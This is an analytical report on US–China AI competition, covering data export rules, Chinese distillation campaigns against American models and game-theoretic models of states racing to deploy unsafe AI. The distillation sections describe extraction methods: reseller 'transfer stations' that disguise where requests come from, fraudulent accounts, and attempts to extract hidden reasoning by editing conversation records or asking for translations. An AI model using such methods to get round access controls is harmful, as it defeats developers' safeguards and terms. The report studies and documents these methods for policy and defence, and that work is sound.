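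The United States has left it to the courts to decide whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. In June 2025 a California court found that training on lawfully acquired books might be fair use, but let authors pursue Anthropic over pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion that September, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). OpenAI had already invoked rivalry with China in March 2025, when it told the White House that the AI race would be effectively over if American companies lost fair use while Chinese developers had free access to data.

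Governments have more control over medical files, weather measurements, satellite images and the results of publicly funded experiments. In February 2024 President Biden ordered limits on transfers of bulk personal data to rival states, mainly because he feared espionage, though the order also mentioned AI development. The Justice Department's rule, which took effect on 8 April 2025, bans or restricts deals that would give such data to China, Russia and four other countries. The threshold is only 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health or financial records. In the same month, the National Institutes of Health barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access databases.

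The US government has also been opening federal data to American researchers. An executive order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission and directed the Department of Energy to combine scientific data sets and supercomputers on one platform for training scientific models.

China had restricted exports of data earlier. Its Data Security Law came into force in 2021, and since September 2022 companies have needed a security review to send "important data" abroad. Beijing relaxed the rules for ordinary business in March 2024. In October 2023 it opened a National Data Administration to get ministries and companies to share and trade data. By mid-2025 the agency counted more than 35,000 "high-quality" data sets totalling over 400 petabytes. Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens of text would take up about 1.2 petabytes. But most of the Chinese total is probably images, video and sensor readings,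 and its size is a poor measure of how much a language model could learn from it.

Lee's argument holds up best for data from product use. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* rates Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video data at least as highly as Apple's or Google's. However, Xiaomi and ByteDance compete with smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot and have little reason to share their data with them. A national total therefore overstates what any one Chinese laboratory can train on.

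Battlefield data comes from armies at war. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, describes how the war in Ukraine revived interest in military AI and showed planners the value of commercial technology. By late 2024 one Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of drone video, which developers can use to train a model to recognise vehicles under camouflage or through smoke. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies would be able to train AI on Ukraine's combat data. Two months later Ukraine opened a platform where they can do so without direct access to the sensitive databases, so Ukraine does not have to hand over copies it could never recover.

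China has not fought a major war since 1979 and would have to simulate combat data or get it from a partner such as Russia. Combat footage also loses value quickly because both sides keep changing their drones and jammers.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming job with tests. A good task is hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, and its check is difficult to cheat. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, says finding good prompts is often the hardest part of preparing training data (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Neither state can easily deny the other these tasks, since any country with good engineers can write them. Interconnected predicts that Chinese suppliers will meet the demand just as American ones do, because the business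 is easy to enter.

### How distillation works

A laboratory that lacks good training examples can get a stronger model to write them. In this process, called distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher". In the original technique, described by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. Customers of a closed model normally see only its answers, so a rival has to train its student on those.

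A Chinese laboratory that wants to distil a closed American model first needs access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell to companies in China. Chinese developers therefore go through resellers called transfer stations, which disguise where requests come from. They write prompts aimed at a skill their own model lacks, such as repairing large programs, and collect the answers. They discard the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and train their model to predict the rest token by token, just as it learned earlier from web pages.

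A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a small case in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

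The most valuable output is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. American companies now mostly hide this reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of how much hiding it helps. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 percent. Hiding the full reasoning made a clear difference, but the student trained on summaries was still capable.

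In February 2026, Lambert argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation is a shortcut to more compute for companies with more money than chips. This is true, but it understates the benefit, because the follower mainly gains from computation the leader has already done in training. A teacher model with a trillion active parameters could generate 400 billion tokens with under 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of a percent of the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run.

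### How large were the campaigns?

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), released in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The company also accused Alibaba in June. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges across about 49,000 accounts.

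| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Such campaigns are hard to spot. The Alibaba figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, over 45 days and almost 25,000 accounts. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, so Anthropic has to look for similar prompts and coordinated timing across accounts.

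Nobody outside Anthropic has checked these numbers, and the company has an interest in them as a competitor and a supporter of chip controls. But OpenAI told Congress in February that it had also seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, according to Defense One (2026). The Chinese papers in the Reuters review describe the practice openly, though on a much smaller scale.

Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies and said these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

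Some of the details are hard to accept as written. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 the following month. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but DeepSeek could not have used GPT-5 or Sonnet 4.5 to train the original R1, which startled Washington after its release in January 2025.

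China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures against any American sanctions, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry called the accusations smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). But in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, an American official told Reuters, though they made no firm commitment.

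Beijing also accuses Washington of a double standard, because American companies learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its own model. Fudan University points to Cursor, an American company that built a coding model on top of Kimi K2.5 and at first did not say so. These examples do not address the American complaint, which is about false accounts and broken terms of service, because Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K2.5 for others to use.

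### What has the United States done about it?

On 22 April 2026 a House committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would require the government to assess these campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day the White House science office promised in a memorandum to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable, but it did not name any company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information about suspected campaigns.

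In mid-November, Hansen (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill. A second, bipartisan bill would provide federal guidance on distillation attacks, Johnson reported in October (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). As of that month, the US government had not put any Chinese laboratory on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

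The companies moved faster. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data distillers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. New accounts can no longer edit the record of a conversation, which had been one way to extract hidden reasoning. A separate program looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as requests to translate it into another language. Anthropic has also turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company acknowledges that distillers can go to a competitor with weaker defences, and that competitor would gain paying customers.

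### How much of Chinese progress can distillation explain?

The American official who described the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

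Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. Copied answers help most when a laboratory enters a new field, since they give its model something to imitate. The model then goes through a long stretch of reinforcement learning, in which it has to generate its own attempts on the laboratory's chips. As that stage grows, Lambert argues, distillation contributes a smaller share of the final result. The strongest model is often not the best one to copy, and copying some models unexpectedly makes the new model worse.

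The security agencies say that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect on it. The agencies may have evidence that Lambert has not seen, but their dating of DeepSeek's teacher models is a reason to treat the claim with caution.

Most of China's progress in catching up with American AI came before the largest known distillation campaigns, so the timing does not fit well with distillation as the explanation. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP shows the American lead shrinking from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign from mid-2025 and those of Alibaba and MiniMax from late 2025. Earlier distillation may have escaped notice, and SCSP cautions that the index cannot separate copying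 from Chinese engineering.

In October 2026, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the American lead was three to six months and could widen to nine if distillation became impossible, according to Parekh, who cites *The Information*. Distillation would then be worth three to six months, which is a large part of China's current position but does not explain why it has strong models at all. Interconnected predicts that a cut-off would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because the large technology companies have more data of their own.

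Followers learn from much more than the outputs of a leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how laboratories with less compute can replicate the innovations of those with more. They can do this from published papers, without querying the leader's model.

### Why data is harder to control than chips

The 32 trillion tokens that the example run needs under the square-root rule would take up about 130 terabytes, which fits on half a dozen large hard drives. A thief can copy a data set without removing the original, so the owner may never find out, unlike the owner of a stolen chip.

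Washington can revoke a chip licence or switch off a rented server, but it can't remove what a Chinese model has already learned from Claude. If the model's developer has published its parameters, copies may exist all over the world. A government can sometimes cut off new drone footage or access to the latest model, but it can rarely recover data that others already have.

Copying data weakens a standoff because it can improve a model without any visible sign. Suppose Arden and Belmar are rival states, and Belmar copies enough good examples to train a given model with half the compute. Even if Arden's analysts have counted Belmar's chips correctly, their estimate of what Belmar can build is now wrong by a factor of two. They can't inspect the data, and if Belmar promised to delete it, they couldn't confirm that it had. Copying could also pass dangerous abilities to states and groups that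 never agreed to hold back. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing their parameters multiplies the risk.

The damage to a standoff is limited, however, because data is useless for training without chips. Belmar still needs them to train its model and run the long stage of reinforcement learning. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) also urges the White House to treat distillation and access to chips as linked. Counting chips therefore still gives Arden a rough upper limit on what Belmar can do, if Arden leaves a margin for better data. Theft of a finished model's parameters would do more damage, because Belmar could then skip the training.

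Leaks might also reduce the pressure to rush. If Belmar can copy much of Arden's new model within months, Arden gains less by finishing first and has less reason to cut its tests short. Hansen draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that stopping distillation would give the United States more time to develop its models safely. Each argument fits a different reason for wanting a lead. A government that wants lasting dominance gains less from rushing if its lead won't last. But a government that wants time to test its models without falling behind loses some of that time with every leak, and may hurry to regain it.

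Arden can also stop Belmar from distilling a model by keeping the model inside the laboratory. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access to its models, because the business is too important. But a company can sell one model and keep a stronger one for its own research. Belmar can't collect answers from a model it can't query, so the risk of leaks discourages a hurried public release more than hurried use by a laboratory or an army.

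## Why would a state deploy AI that it thinks is unsafe?

A government may deploy an AI system it believes is dangerous because it expects a rival to deploy a similar one first if it waits. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this makes sense for the government, even if the outcome is terrible for everyone.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Two countries can be stuck in one if each rushes to deploy AI because it sees the other rushing. Both may wish that neither had started, but whichever slowed down alone would lose.

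People who favour racing often argue that if their side doesn't build the technology, someone worse will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post that disputes this argument, points out that the argument treats AI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Formal models give the argument mixed support. In some, the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy, while in others the possibility of a large enough catastrophe makes restraint stable.

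### How rivalry erodes precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model from which much of the later work starts. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

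The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's working AI is worth 1 − e to a team, where e measures the hostility between teams. It ranges from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

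Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams have chosen the same safety level, *s*, and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1 in *n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

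*s = μ / (e × n)*

In a model of the race with two fully hostile teams, where μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) is 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 out of 1, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent, because a team with many rivals would probably have lost anyway and has less to lose by taking risks. Halving the hostility in the two-team example removes the risk entirely. A higher μ also reduces the risk.

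Knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous. If every team's capability is public, a team that trails by a gap of Δ must set its safety at least Δ below the leader's to overtake. If the leader's safety is *s*, overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to the trailing team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without giving the trailing team a reason to overtake. This limit rises with the size of the lead, so a leader that is barely ahead must drop nearly all its precautions.

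Teams that know only their own capability behave differently. The weak ones gamble and the strong ones take more care, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team happens to be weak. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every capability public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
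| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but governments can hardly choose it. Publicity is safer than secrecy when hostility is low and skill matters little, but more dangerous when hostility is high and skill matters a lot. Extra teams don't always add danger, because if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

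In this model the state with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number called decisiveness. If two states' scores differ by 0.1, the one ahead wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6, and 99 percent at 50. The danger generally rises with decisiveness, because states are more tempted to cut corners when doing so is almost sure to change the result.

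Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of the gap between states reduces the danger. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while states that discover they are level drop their precautions. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, luck matters so much that even level rivals gain little from dropping precautions.

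Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb as their historical example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on speed. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one. Much of frontier AI now fits that description, since developers build each model by enlarging or improving methods they already know. If so, publicising exactly how close the two countries are could be risky.

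The model also covers races in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each state's precautions reduce only part of the risk. This seems closer to the AI race than a model in which only the winner deploys, since the country that comes second will probably still deploy its system.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* focuses on the state that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state avoids a risky technology unless it catches up. The danger arises when the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is close enough to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players' unsafe choices also depended on how the competition stood, not on the level of risk.

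The models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu cover only knowledge of a rival's strength. Players never learn whether a rival is holding back, because everyone chooses a safety level once, at the same time. These findings seem to count against watching a rival's chips, but they don't cover a government that sees its rival's safety tests still running, which is quite different from seeing the rival catch up.

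### How the catastrophe drops out of the decision

It seems natural to expect that a big enough catastrophe would frighten both sides into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Tan's model has two states that can each deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI). The state that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower:

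*leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D*

Here V is the value of the AI, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the harm a catastrophe would do to each state. I is what the leader has to invest, and S is the share of the benefits that goes to the follower. A state deploys once it expects to do better by leading than by following.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines because the follower suffers as much as the leader. Setting the two payoffs equal removes it, which leaves

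*deployment threshold = I / ((1 − 2S)π)*

If the winner takes everything (S = 0), with I = 1 and π = 0.5, each state will deploy the AI once it is worth more than 2, whether the loss from a catastrophe would be 100 or 1,000.

Now let V be 50 and D be 100. The leader can expect 25 from the AI, minus 50 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for the investment, for a total of −26. The follower can expect −50. Each state would rather lose 26 than 50, so it tries to deploy first, even though both would get 0 if neither deployed.

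Tan calls the range of values in which the states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example it runs from 2 to 102, and if D rises to 1,000, it runs from 2 to 1,002. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the region but doesn't make either state wait longer.

A higher probability of catastrophe raises the threshold, because no state can collect the prize after a catastrophe. If the chance of safety fell from 50 percent to 5 percent, the threshold would rise from 2 to 20, which is still far too low to keep the states from deploying unsafe AI.

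Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where π is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used:

*first-strike threshold = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

With the same numbers, raising D from 100 to 1,000 lifts this threshold from 102 to 1,002, so a more destructive war makes striking first less attractive. As the enemy's ability to retaliate becomes more certain, π falls towards 0 and the threshold rises without limit. In a shorter version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, Tan writes that in the AI race, mutually assured destruction "is no longer a deterrent; it is merely a baseline condition".

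When S is 0, the first-strike threshold is exactly the upper edge of the suicide region. The nuclear and AI cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. In the nuclear case it stays at peace, which is worth 0, while in the AI case its rival deploys. Waiting would not be worth 0 in the nuclear case either if the enemy were certain to attack tomorrow. If a state could trust its AI rival to wait, D would return to the calculation. The catastrophe drops out of the AI calculation because each state assumes that someone will run the risk.

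#### The belief that one's own side is safer

The cancellation also requires both states to be equally safe. If a state believes that its own AI is safer than its rival's, a larger catastrophe makes it deploy sooner. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium":

*saviour premium = D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)*

Suppose a state thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 percent chance. If D is 100, the premium is 10. This is more than the investment of 1, so the state would deploy first even if the AI had no other value. The premium can also be negative, when a state thinks its rival is more careful and so has a reason to let the rival deploy first. The US and Chinese governments seem unlikely to think this of each other.

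A "warning shot", a serious AI accident that stops short of global disaster, may therefore not make governments more cautious, as many people hope it would. In Tan's model, an accident that only raised estimates of D would not change how equally safe rivals behave. If each side thought itself the safer one, the accident would speed both up.

#### Two remedies

Someone who cared equally about both countries would count the catastrophe twice. In the example with D at 100, they would wait until the AI was worth 202. Tan looks for ways to raise the states' own threshold of 2 to that level.

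The first remedy is liability. A state or company would deposit a large sum before deploying AI, and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would face this cost, so it wouldn't cancel out. Tan calculates that the sum must equal 2D, or 200 in the example. But in Tan's formula the leader pays only if the AI proves unsafe, while in the text it loses the money for any uncertified deployment. If the penalty were certain, it would only need to be 100.

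No one could pay either sum if D is the cost of global ruin, as Tan acknowledges. Liability works better for disasters that the world would survive, and a smaller penalty still raises the threshold somewhat. Liability is also harder to apply to states, because no court can make the United States or China pay.

The other remedy is to share the gains from AI. Tan borrows the idea of a windfall clause, an agreement to redistribute them. If the follower is sure of a good share, coming second is less frightening. But the share has to be very large, at 49.5 percent when D is 100 and 49.95 percent when D is 1,000. The winner would also have to keep its promise, and if it gained the complete dominance that the model assumes, nobody could force it to hand over almost half.

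### When danger makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reached a more hopeful result. In its model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to reach AGI gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is below one half.

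Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings the cost c on everyone. It pays only if

*(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c*

If first place is worth 100, second place 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. If the danger is below 24, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. Above 24, they are in a coordination game, where each prefers to stay cautious as long as the other does. Mutual caution is then stable, but so is mutual acceleration, because a country facing an accelerating rival suffers c either way.

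Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Ordinary AI brings some benefit in the meantime, and if caution brings more of it than acceleration, the countries may stay cautious. This incentive works best while AGI is far off. Suppose c is 14, so that accelerating gains a net 10. If AGI has a 1 percent chance of arriving in each round, caution needs to yield only about 0.1 more per round than acceleration, but if the chance is 50 percent, it must yield 10 more. Short timelines can therefore end cooperation that worked well when AGI seemed distant. When the danger outweighs the value of the lead, however, the arrival of AGI gives the countries no such reason to accelerate.

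Countries can also threaten to punish each other. Each might promise to stay cautious until the other accelerates, and then accelerate permanently. This threat is weak if the other country can accelerate in secret, or if the race could end before any punishment begins. In related work for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared risks that accumulate over time and concludes that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

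#### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, or to pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from a catastrophe, C, can be much larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues had treated a disaster as no worse than losing to a bitter enemy.

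Their model produces four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race, because they fear the rival's victory more than the catastrophe.
- **Trust:** each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, whatever they expect of the other.
- **Subversion:** the state in front pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

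The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show which of these worlds two equal rivals are in. If the winner takes all and a pausing state still beats a racing one 18 percent of the time, the rivals are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9. If luck matters more and the pausing state wins 32 percent of the time, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

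Subversion requires unequal rivals. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both states pause, the state behind can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing alone. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader still prefers to pause while its rival prefers to race. A large lead can therefore make the leader more responsible while giving its rival a chance to gain by racing.

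Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards restraint because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the governments' first safety summits and institutes. This is the weakest part of their case because public worry may not change what a government does. In January 2025, President Trump also revoked one of their main examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

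#### A problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race strengthen the case for winning but also make the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower any other country's military, then losing control of it would threaten the owner as well. Such an advantage would also require AI to improve very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it.

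They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for the kind of coordination game in the RAND report. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore does better by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, but by defecting if it expects the other to defect.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a state that fears extinction could decide to go ahead. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it deploys because that is the smaller risk. Anything that brought the chance of China building one below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if the technology became no safer.

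### One example that fits both results

Tan finds that danger doesn't affect the decision, while in the other models it is the main reason for restraint. Both can be right. Suppose two equal states each choose to race or pause, where winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins. If either races, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

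| The state's choice | Its rival's choice | The state's expected payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7 | −0.65 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15C | −0.15 | −1.5 |
| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −1.075 |

If the rival is racing, the state faces the same 15 percent risk whatever it does. The term 0.15C therefore appears in both of its options and drops out when they are compared, which is Tan's cancellation. Racing leaves the state 0.425 better off, however large C is.

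If the rival is pausing, the risk exists only if the state itself races. Pausing is then the better choice when 0.5 exceeds 0.85 − 0.15C, or when C is above about 2.3. The formula of Roussel and colleagues gives the same figure under these assumptions. The table is a Prisoner's Dilemma when C is 1 and a problem of trust when C is 10.

Danger can therefore keep two states that are pausing from starting a race, but it can't make either stop once each is sure the other is racing. Tan explains the disagreement with RAND in much the same way, since the RAND report describes countries deciding whether to start a race and Tan models countries already in one. Abraham and colleagues agree that a country should accelerate if it believes its rival will.

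The danger cancels out of the decision completely only if the state is certain that its rival will not pause, and real governments are seldom that sure. When C is 3, the state should pause only if it sees at least an 81 percent chance that its rival will pause. When C is 10, the threshold falls to 27 percent, and when C is 100, to about 3 percent. A serious accident might therefore persuade governments to hold back, contrary to Tan's prediction, if each thought the accident might have shaken the other too.

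More rivals make restraint harder. With five equal states instead of two, each has a one in five chance of winning if all of them pause. Pausing is then the better choice only if C exceeds 4.3. Each state also has to trust four others. If each of those four is 90 percent likely to pause, and they decide independently, the chance that all four pause is 66 percent.

### How well do the assumptions hold?

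The example's result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a state that pauses can never win. In the model of Roussel and colleagues it sometimes can, and a state then pauses even against a racing rival if C is large enough. The other is that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their own model. If one racing state brought a 15 percent risk and two brought 20 percent, a state would do better to pause alone once C exceeded 8, so the danger could lead one state to pause first even if it didn't trust its rival to follow.

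A second racer could plausibly add to the danger, because two hurried projects give two chances for something to go wrong. The exception is if the first project to deploy wins everything, which these models all either assume or leave as a parameter to set.

#### States as single actors

The models treat each country as a single decision-maker with one set of payoffs, but companies build the systems, officials decide how to use them and presidents face elections. Roussel and colleagues note that a party trying to keep the White House may favour short-term choices that harm the country in the long run. A company may fear bankruptcy more than a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

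Leaders' interests can also differ from those of their countries. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have overwhelming power at home, which could make a coup much easier. They present this as a reason for a democracy not to race, but it could also motivate an ambitious ruler to race, even at risks that the country as a whole would refuse.

Some of the people involved describe their position as a problem of trust. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both men would have preferred to keep going while the others stopped, so their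 answers suggest that they face a different problem. The evidence is weak, because it is easy to favour a pause that nobody expects.

#### Equal beliefs about risk

The example gives both states the same estimate of the danger, but a race can also start when only one of them thinks the risk is low. Suppose one government puts the chance of catastrophe from racing at 1 percent. That government will race even if its rival pauses, unless C is above 49. The other government may accept the 15 percent figure and strongly want to pause, but if it knows its rival's estimate, it will expect the rival to race and will race too.

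So persuading only one side of the danger may achieve little. It could even backfire if that side decides that only it is careful enough to be trusted with the technology. Evidence would help more if both governments accepted it and each knew that the other did.

#### Deployment as a single, irreversible act

Most of these models end with a single decision about deployment, but real deployment happens in steps, and a government can reverse some of them, for instance by switching off an AI system that runs in its own data centres. Each new system also brings a new decision, so a country that rushed one deployment need not rush the next.

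Fudenberg and Koh model a continuing decision instead of a single one. Two firms advance a technology, and the risk of a disaster that ruins both rises as the leading firm advances. Each firm can stop at any moment, and the other sees it stop. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the model may also apply to countries such as the United States and China.

A firm keeps advancing while the extra profit outweighs the extra risk. If advancing raises its profits at a rate of 10 percent a year and the chance of disaster is 4 percent a year, it continues. Eventually the risk outweighs the gain, even for a firm that assumes its rival will advance no further. Either firm can then stop safely, because it knows the other will see this and also prefer to stop. Danger does lead to restraint in this case, but competing firms still advance at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

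The result depends on each firm learning quickly and reliably when its rival stops. If the delay is long, a firm may achieve nothing by stopping alone, and both may continue until disaster is certain. With better but imperfect monitoring, both stop, but they go somewhat too far because each wants the other to stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh then add the fear that the rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. To isolate the effect of trust, they assume that both firms would stop immediately if each knew that the other would. With little trust, the firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

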